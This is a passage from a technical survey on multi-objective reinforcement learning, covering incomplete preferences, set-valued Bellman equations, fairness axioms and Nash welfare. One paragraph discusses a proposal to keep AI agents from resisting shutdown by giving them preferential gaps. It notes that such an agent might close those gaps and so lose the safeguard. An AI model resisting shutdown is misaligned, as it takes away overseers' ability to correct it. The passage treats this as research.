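The choice between the rules depends partly on why the preferences are incomplete. If the user has definite weights that the designer doesn't know, c is never the user's best option, and the convex coverage set is enough. If the user has no definite weights, no available policy is better than c, and leaving it out removes a policy the user might reasonably pick.

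Evren gives an example that favours E-admissibility. An academic called Klaus must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another specialises in vegetarian food, and a third serves both at lower quality. Klaus cannot rank any two of them, so the third is maximal. But if its food is worth less than half as much to the guest as the right specialist's, tossing a coin between the specialists is better whichever food the guest prefers. Since Klaus can always toss a coin, he has a reason to avoid the third restaurant. The argument is weaker for the patients who object to a random choice of medicine.

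The rules also differ in what a designer can learn by asking about two policies at a time. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) derives both rules from axioms about choice, and maximality requires the extra axiom that choices between pairs determine all other choices. Pairwise questions are therefore enough to find the maximal policies. They aren't enough for E-admissibility, because c is acceptable against a alone and against b alone, but not when both are available. One can still recover a set of utility functions from choices among more options. *Justifiable choice* (Heller, 2009) gives an axiom under which there is a unique convex set of utility functions such that a person chooses an option exactly when it is best under at least one of them.

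Convexity matters because E-admissibility can give different answers for two sets U that represent the same preferences. Two utility functions, one for the amount of each mineral, represent Pareto dominance, and so does the set of all their non-negative weighted sums. Suppose a new site d yields (0.7,0.7). It is best for equal weights, so it is E-admissible if U contains all the weighted sums. If U contains only the two original functions, d is not E-admissible, because a is best for the first mineral and b for the second. According to *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021), Levi argued for E-admissibility only when U is convex.

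A weight of zero on the second mineral causes another problem, because (1,0) then ties with (1,0.5). Excluding zero weights solves this in a finite process with random policies, because the value vectors form a shape with flat sides and every undominated policy is best for some positive weights. This fails for curved sets. If the available value vectors filled a quarter of a disc of radius 1, (1,0) would be undominated, but any positive weights would favour some other point.

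Evren avoids both problems by changing the meaning of strict preference. The person strictly prefers L to M only if every function in U gives L a higher expected utility, where U is convex and compact (in finite dimensions, bounded and including its boundary). Maximality and E-admissibility then agree on every convex set of lotteries. The drawback is that an owner whose U includes a function that counts only the first mineral no longer strictly prefers (1,0.5) to (1,0).

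The DUS has a similar relation to its convex version, the CDUS, which also takes mixtures into account. With two objectives and finitely many policies and outcomes, every policy in the CDUS is best for some multivariate risk-averse user, which follows from a separating-plane argument.

### Where the set U comes from

Many systems learn a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of runs. The usual methods assume a person can always state a preference or indifference, and researchers often discard the pairs that people can't compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as an answer that reveals a conflict between objectives, and uses it to infer a vector of rewards.

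Their model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The score for preferring the first run is half the sum of its advantages over the second on all objectives. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of these advantages, multiplied by a sensitivity parameter, and the score for indifference is constant. Suppose there are two objectives, the sensitivity is 1, the indifference score is 1 and "incomparable" gets no extra constant. If the first run is better by 4 on both objectives, the model gives a 94% probability that it is preferred. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 98%.

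The sensitivity has to be chosen carefully. With the same settings, a run that is better than another by 10 on one objective and by 1 on the other gets the answer "incomparable" with a probability of 70%, although it is better on both. A sensitivity of about 0.71 would make the boundary between the two answers match Pareto dominance when differences are large.

Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the behaviour they want has a convex loss function when there are two or more objectives, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer when two options differ by (10,−10) or (−10,10) on two objectives, but not when they differ by (0,0). A convex loss doesn't allow this because (0,0) is halfway between the other two differences. Drago and colleagues assume the designer knows the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number that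 fits a given set of comparisons is computationally hard.

A group's U can come from its members' sets. Kurata and Nakamura build on Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's 2015 extension of Harsanyi's theorem. If the group considers L at least as good as M whenever every member does, then each utility function in U is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. But U may leave out most of these sums. For example, three mine owners who share the same doubts about the weights could form a group that has no doubts about them.

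Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second principle, that the group must not consider L at least as good as M if no member does. Provided there are two outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order, the group's set must then include a weighted sum for every way of choosing one function from each member. Together, the two principles imply that if all members have the same set U, the group has it too.

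### Choosing one step at a time

People with cyclic preferences can lose money by following them. Incomplete preferences can also lead to losses, although they permit the harmful choices without requiring them. Suppose the owner who cannot compare (3,1) with (1,4) swaps (3,1) for (1,4). They can't compare (1,4) with (2.9,1) either, and they swap again. Their preferences permit both swaps, but they end up with (2.9,1), which is worse than the (3,1) they started with. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse.

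Remembering past offers doesn't help the agent when chance determines which choice it faces, for example when it reaches one of two states with equal probability.

| State | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,0) | (0,1) |
| 2 | (1,0) | (0,4) |

In each state, neither option dominates the other. An agent that takes (0,1) in state 1 and (1,0) in state 2 averages (0.5,0.5), while one that takes (4,0) and (0,4) averages (2,2). The first agent's policy is dominated, even though its choice in every state is maximal and it never passes up a better option in any single run.

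The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* argues along these lines that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, because the system can commit or modify itself to have more complete preferences and do strictly better by its original ones. In the example, it could adopt any fixed weights with a ratio between 1/4 and 4. The post reverses the position one of its authors took in an earlier post.

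*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is a formal reply to this objection. An agent can avoid the loss without changing its preferences by comparing whole policies before it starts, choosing an undominated one and following it. But the objection is partly right about the agent's behaviour. If random policies are available in a finite process, every undominated policy is best for some fixed positive weights, so an agent that follows one acts as if it had those weights. Its incompleteness shows only in its initial choice, which may stay the same when another policy is slightly improved, and in other environments, where it may act on different weights.

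The dispute matters for a proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. One requirement of the proposal is that an agent not mind shifting probability between runs in which shutdown happens at different times. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that this holds in general only if the agent has preferential gaps between such runs. If the agent had a reason to complete its preferences, it might close these gaps.

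### Recursions for sets of value vectors

An agent that compares whole policies needs a way to find policies to compare. With a single reward, dynamic programming can keep only the best value in each state because of Bellman's principle, which says that the best plan from today contains the best plan from tomorrow. The principle can fail for a fixed weighted sum of objectives that have different discount factors.

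In the procrastinator example with equal weights, the best plan starting tomorrow is to play once before working. Ordinary dynamic programming therefore keeps that plan and discards always working, whose return vector for play and work is (0, 3.00). But the best plan today is to play now and always work from tomorrow, which requires the discarded vector.

A set-valued Bellman principle avoids this by keeping all attainable vectors, or at least the undominated ones, at every step. The user can choose from the complete set for the first day, and the agent then follows the continuation that produced the chosen vector. In the example, the agent aims for (0,3.00) tomorrow. That vector is best for weights of 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work, which are the changing weights Pitis derived.

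*Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (Kováčová and Rudloff, 2020, dating from 2018) established such a principle for investors who want a high expected final wealth and low risk. Researchers usually combine the two objectives into one score, which violates Bellman's principle. Kováčová and Rudloff instead work backwards with the set of all attainable pairs of mean and risk, extended to include every worse pair. They prove that, under mild conditions, today's set follows from tomorrow's sets. The investor picks a pair on the boundary of the initial set, and the strategy that achieves it corresponds to weights on the two objectives that vary with time and market conditions. Earlier methods had to find these weights in advance, but here the solution produces them. Kováčová and Rudloff solved the problem for a market with two assets over 2,500 periods, or ten years of daily trading.

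Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, proved a version in November 2026 for endless processes with finitely many states and actions and a common discount factor. A fixed weighted sum satisfies Bellman's principle in this setting, so the benefit of the sets is that nobody has to choose weights first. In a process with one state, the equation for the set 𝒱 of attainable value vectors is

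𝒱 = {r + γv : r in K, v in 𝒱},

where K contains the average rewards that the agent can get in one step by choosing at random. For the process with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), K is the triangle with those corners. With γ = 0.9, the solution is a triangle ten times as large, with corners (30,0), (0,30) and (10,10). Its undominated edge runs from (30,0) to (0,30).

The equation has other solutions, such as the inside of the triangle without its edges, or the empty set. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the correct set is the largest bounded solution. Any vector in a bounded solution is a reward plus γ times another vector in the solution, which is itself a reward plus γ times another, and so on. After n steps, the remainder is multiplied by γⁿ, so it becomes negligible as n grows, and the rewards along the way define a policy that attains the vector.

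With several states, the recursion must track which vectors come from the same policy. Feinstein and colleagues describe a process with states A and B in which the actions do not affect the transitions. One action always has cost (1,0) and the other (0,1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the first action from A gives a total cost of (10,0), and always taking the second from B gives (0,10). No policy that depends only on the time and the current state achieves both, because the agent may reach the same state at the same time from either start and must then act in the same way. The main theorem therefore uses a set of functions, each listing one policy's values from all states. Separate sets for each state also satisfy a recursion, but a user who picks one vector from each may need a policy that depends on the starting state.

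## Dropping independence: fairness, worst cases and constraints

People with incomplete preferences or strict priorities can still satisfy independence. The axiom is harder to keep when the objectives represent people, because people care about how a decision was made as well as how it turned out. Limits on average harm and several cautious rules about bad outcomes also conflict with it.

### Diamond's coin toss

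In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of independence. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to a kidney. Giving it to Ann produces the vector (1,0), and giving it to Ben produces (0,1), so the two outcomes are equally good. By independence, mixing each outcome with (0,1) in equal proportions must produce two equally good mixtures. The first mixture is a fair coin toss, and the second gives Ben the kidney for certain. So the toss can't be better than choosing Ben.

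Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ann a fair chance. He accepted independence for individuals choosing for themselves, but held that a society also cares about the process of choice. The lotteries are the same as those between mining sites a and b, but there is only one kidney, so long-run averages can't justify the toss.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social choices are not exempt from the axioms. After the coin toss, one person has the kidney and the other doesn't, just as if a doctor had chosen. People also receive advantages at birth by a kind of lottery, and few think this makes the resulting inequality fair. A defender of independence can still recommend tossing a coin because it prevents favouritism and reassures the loser, since a utility function can include these benefits.

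Someone who values the toss also has to explain why they wouldn't toss again afterward. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. The child who loses the toss asks for another toss, since their mother prefers tossing to choosing. She refuses because the child has already had a chance. Her answer is natural, but it gives weight to something that could have happened and didn't, which independence forbids.

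### Putting fairness into the outcome

Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ben gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the kidney because a doctor chose him" are then different outcomes, and the second may be worse. The toss is no longer a mix of the doctor's two possible choices, so preferring it doesn't violate independence.

However, if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, every apparent violation can be explained away and the axiom rules out nothing. Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other, but then we must settle what fairness requires before we can apply the axiom. The expected-utility theorem also requires preferences over lotteries that now make little sense, such as one that gives "Ben gets the kidney after a fair toss" with certainty, even though Ben could lose a fair toss.

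A reinforcement learning agent's history records its actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. An agent that always picks Ben and one that tosses an internal coin produce the same history whenever the coin comes up for Ben, so no reward computed from that history can treat them differently. The designer could put the coin in the environment, where the history would record the toss, and reward the agent for following the result. A history also omits what else could have happened, as with the driver in fog, so Pitis doubts that preferences over histories should satisfy independence at all.

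### Axioms for welfare functions

Economists have also proposed axioms about fairness itself. A welfare function W turns a vector with one amount per person into a single number. Assume that the amounts are positive and that W is continuous and rises with each person's amount. Four further axioms are common:

- Symmetry: swapping two people's amounts doesn't change W.
- Transfer principle: moving an amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises W if it is smaller than the gap between them.
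- Scale invariance: multiplying everyone's amounts by the same positive number never changes a ranking.
- Separability: when some people get the same amounts in two vectors, the ranking doesn't depend on what those amounts are.

With at least three people, a theorem of Debreu's shows that separability makes the ranking additive, and symmetry means that everyone has the same function f. The ranking then follows f(v₁) + … + f(vₙ). Scale invariance requires

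f(λx) = a(λ)f(x) + b(λ)

for some numbers a(λ) > 0 and b(λ). If we write x as eˢ, this becomes the kind of equation that memoryless utilities satisfy, whose solutions are linear or exponential in s. So f is a logarithm or a power of x, up to constants. The welfare function therefore ranks vectors in the same order as a power mean,

W_p(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The transfer principle holds only if p is below 1. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches Nash welfare, (v₁v₂…vₙ)^(1/n), which corresponds to the logarithm. As p approaches −∞, the power mean approaches the smallest amount.

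Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the generalised Gini function,

w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎,

where v₍₁₎ is the smallest amount, v₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The weights are positive and decreasing, so worse-off people count for more. This function is a weighted sum of the running totals in the Lorenz criterion that Perny, Weng and colleagues applied to decision processes. It satisfies symmetry, the transfer principle and scale invariance, but not separability. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, (4,4,0) beats (9,1,0) by 12 to 11, but (9,1,10) beats (4,4,10) by 31 to 30. The third person's amount changes the ranking even though it is the same in both options.

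The table compares two value vectors for two people.

| Welfare function | (9,1) | (4,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Power mean with p = ½ | 4 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest amount | 1 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 5/9 and 4/9 | 4.56 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.67 | 4 |

The axioms thus leave someone to choose p or the Gini weights, and that choice determines whether the unequal vector is preferred.

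### The case for Nash welfare

A stronger form of scale invariance removes this freedom. It requires that multiplying only one person's amounts by a constant never changes a ranking. In logarithms, this multiplication adds a constant to one entry of every vector. A continuous ranking that is unaffected by such shifts must order vectors by a weighted sum of the logarithms. Symmetry makes the weights equal, so only Nash welfare is left.

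In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2022) prove a version of this result for policies. Their axioms are Pareto optimality, anonymity (their name for symmetry), continuity, and a condition that comparisons depend only on the ratio between each person's values under the two policies. If every state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies these axioms ranks policies by Nash welfare. Ranking by the smallest value violates Pareto optimality and the ratio condition, while the generalised Gini violates only the ratio condition. Strictly, Nash welfare satisfies Pareto optimality only when every value is positive, since (2,0) dominates (1,0) but both have a Nash welfare of zero.

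Mandal and Gan also prove that the best policy for Nash welfare gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises the smallest value. The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee. If V* is the best value vector for Nash welfare and V is any other achievable one, then moving from V* towards V can't raise the sum of the logarithms. This implies

V₁/V*₁ + … + Vₙ/V*ₙ ≤ n.

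No single term can exceed n, so everyone gets at least 1/n of the most that any policy could give them.

Invariance to each person's scale is useful when nobody knows how to compare units. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to gather gold, gems and swords. When the rewards were equal, an agent that maximised a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems. An agent that maximised Nash welfare gathered roughly the same balanced mix in both cases.

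But Nash welfare depends on where zero is. It ranks (4,4) above (9,1), but adding 10 to every utility makes the products 196 and 209, which reverses the order. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have neither a natural unit nor a natural zero. With Nash welfare, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, but the designer must still choose a zero for each person.

For losses, the transfer principle reverses the condition on p. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) calls the combined loss of several groups "malfare" and characterises it as the power means with p ≥ 1. With p = 2, losses of 5.5 for each of two groups are better than losses of 9 and 1, even though the average loss is 5.5 rather than 5. The paper finds malfare easier to learn from data than welfare, partly because a power mean with p ≥ 1 never changes by more than the largest change in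 any entry, so small errors in the estimated losses cause only small errors in malfare. Nash welfare can magnify errors near zero. If one group's utility is 1, raising the other's from 0 to 0.0001 raises Nash welfare from 0 to 0.01.

### Fair chances and fair results

These axioms are about comparing fixed vectors, so they don't determine whether to apply W to the value vector V or to the return vector G. Siddique et al. and Mandal and Gan apply it to V, as in SER, while Fan et al. apply it to G, as in ESR. With the fair welfare functions above, only ESR satisfies independence.

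Fan and colleagues defend their choice with an example like that of the two medical treatments. Under SER, Nash welfare favours a coin toss between (1,0) and (0,1) over always getting slightly less than (0.5,0.5), although the toss leaves somebody with nothing in every run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that the agent must maximise the welfare of the expected return, because W is non-linear and so maximising expected welfare can't ensure fairness. But non-linearity only explains why the two criteria differ, and isn't a reason to prefer either.

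Neither criterion captures everything that people may mean by fairness.

| Option | Nash welfare of V | Expected Nash welfare of G | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) or (0,1), by coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5,0.5) for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first criterion favors fair chances and the second favors fair results. Someone who prefers an equal split to the toss, and the toss to choosing one person outright, could add the two scores. The sum still violates independence, because it ranks the toss above both of the outcomes the toss can produce.

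Fan and colleagues keep independence but give up Pareto indifference. Expected Nash welfare is 0.5 for an even chance of (1,1) or (0,0) but 0 for an even chance of (1,0) or (0,1), although each person has the same prospects in both. Pitis compares Harsanyi's theorem with the theorems that lead to sums of powers. If the individual values and the overall value are all von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the function applied to each individual value must be linear.

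### Limits on averages

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems, which limit the averages of some objectives, violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the dam operator cares about the electricity produced and the margin by which flood damage stays below a limit. Keeping the reservoir full yields (1,−1), keeping it low yields (0,1), and neglecting it yields (0,−1). The operator wants as much electricity as possible, provided that the average margin isn't negative.

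An even chance of a full or low reservoir averages (0.5,0), which meets the limit. Keeping the reservoir full for certain breaks the limit, so the operator prefers the even chance. Mixing each option equally with keeping the reservoir low changes the even chance to (0.25,0.5) and the full reservoir to (0.5,0). Both mixtures meet the limit, but the second produces more electricity, so the operator now prefers it, which violates independence.

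The operator's preferences violate continuity. The operator ranks the even chance above the low reservoir and the low reservoir above neglect, so continuity requires some mix of the even chance and neglect to be exactly as good as the low reservoir, but no mix is. The even chance only just meets the limit, so adding any probability of neglect breaks the limit and makes the mix worse than the low reservoir. With no neglect, the mix is just the even chance, which is better than the low reservoir. Bowling and colleagues' example of this violation contains a slip, because the history they call infeasible meets the constraint according to their table. Replacing that history with one that breaks the constraint repairs the example.

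### Plans that the agent abandons

Suppose electricity prices are high in half of all years. A full reservoir earns 3 in a high-price year and 1 in a low-price year, a low reservoir earns nothing, and the margins are as before. The process lasts one year, and the operator learns the price before acting. The best plan is to keep the reservoir full in a high-price year and low in a low-price year. It earns 1.5 on average, with an average margin of zero.

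If the price is high, an operator who plans afresh will abandon this plan, because its margin is now −1. The best alternative is to toss a coin between full and low. If the price is low, the original plan has more margin than it needs, so the operator again switches to a coin toss. Replanning therefore lowers average income from 1.5 to 1.

The example also shows why the best policy for a constrained problem may randomise and depend on where the process starts. If the process always started in a low-price year, the coin toss would be optimal in that year, but when the starting price is uncertain, the operator should keep the reservoir low in a low-price year.

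Siddique and colleagues find the same problems when they apply the generalised Gini to discounted values. The dependence on the starting state disappears if the agent maximises long-run average rewards and can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good. The best achievable averages are then the same from every starting state. However, what happens in any finite period then makes no difference.

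### One direction of independence

Under independence, mixing the same lottery into two options, or removing it from both, preserves their ranking. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, keep only the condition on mixing and call it consistency. Mixing can then turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

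They prove that this, together with completeness and transitivity, guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal at every history the agent can reach, provided the process has a fixed length and finitely many observations and actions. The agent therefore never has a reason to abandon that policy. The environment doesn't have to be Markovian, but the agent may need to remember the whole history. An agent with less memory can still be optimal if, for any histories it can't tell apart, some action is best after all of them.

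The proof works backwards from the last step. At each history, the agent chooses the action that leads to the best lottery, given its later choices. An earlier lottery is a mix of later ones, and consistency ensures that replacing part of a mix with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. The proof doesn't use the second direction of independence.

Some strict rules for avoiding danger satisfy consistency but not independence. One of the paper's examples resembles the Safety First axiom, except that only the probability of disaster matters when comparing unsafe plans. If we mix each of two safe plans with the same disaster in the same proportion, they tie, even if one was better before. Similarly, if we rank lotteries by their worst possible outcome, adding the same terrible outcome to two lotteries can make them tie but can't reverse their order. A planner who follows either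 rule therefore has a deterministic optimal policy in such a process, although no expected utility represents the planner's preferences.

Less extreme forms of caution can violate independence more severely. Suppose we rank lotteries by the average of their worst half. Getting 1 for certain beats an even chance of 0 or 3, because the worst halves average 1 and 0. If we mix each lottery equally with getting 5 for certain, the worst halves average 1 and 1.5, so the order reverses.

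Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average also violates consistency. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive. They attribute the difficulty to their axiom about time and suggest adding information to the state. Adding information makes this policy possible, but it doesn't make the ranking an expected utility. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of either scores −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0.

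Diamond's toss and the dam operator's limit violate consistency too, so the weaker axiom doesn't help their defenders. Limits violate consistency when good runs can make up for bad ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares routes around an unsafe region. A limit that allows some time in the region leads to a short cut, whereas a limit of zero leads to the same route as giving safety strict priority. With a limit of zero, no safe run can compensate for an unsafe one.

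### The cost of computing

Keeping independence doesn't always make planning easier. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain constant factor of the highest expected Nash welfare, even if the environment is deterministic. In their proof, each state presents one indivisible item and each action gives it to one person, so a good policy would solve a division problem already known to be hard.

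Under SER, the agent can effectively split an item by randomising. Planning then becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently when the process is known. When the process is unknown, Mandal and Gan prove that, for Nash welfare, the total shortfall during learning can grow exponentially with the number of people. Part of this growth arises because they use the product of the values, which can itself grow exponentially, without taking its nth root.

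Fan and colleagues propose a learning algorithm for ESR that estimates vectors of future returns and chooses actions by the welfare of past and estimated future returns combined. Their proof that the estimates converge has a gap. It assumes that similar tables of estimates lead to similar updates, but a tiny change in the estimates can switch the preferred action from one with returns of (10,1) to one with returns of (1,10).

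Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an algorithm with a guarantee. It plans backwards using the state, the time left and the rewards collected so far, and rounds those rewards down to a grid. If W is smooth enough, a fine enough grid brings the policy's expected welfare as close to the best possible as the designer wants. The running time is proportional to

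|S|²·|A|·(T/α)ᵈ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps, α is the grid spacing and d is the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, five objectives give about 10 billion possible totals. This is compatible with the hardness result, in which the number of people can grow with the problem.

Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers. With five queues, it achieved an average Nash welfare of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for Fan and colleagues' algorithm and 0 for a weighted sum. However, when the goal was to maximize the smaller of two queues' totals, it scored 3.00, while a simple policy that alternated between the queues scored 4.07.

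### Whether to keep the axiom

Designers have a strong case for keeping independence when they mainly want balanced or cautious results. A curved utility function under ESR can express both preferences, and the resulting plan stays optimal as events unfold if the agent remembers what it needs to. When somebody wants a coin toss for its own sake, keeping the axiom also makes the designer ask what the toss achieves, which is useful. If it builds trust or protects against bias, the designer can make that an objective.

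The case for dropping independence is that some goals concern the policy as a whole. If a doctor always chooses Ben, Ann's complaint is that she never had a chance, and a list of who received a kidney can't show that. The risk of abandoned plans also matters less for an artificial agent than for a person, because a designer can fix the policy before deployment and prevent the agent from replanning.

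That commitment is easier to justify when a good run can make up for a bad one. This is true for the alloy maker, but not for the hospital's patients. Similarly, people living below a full reservoir gain nothing when the reservoir above another town is low.
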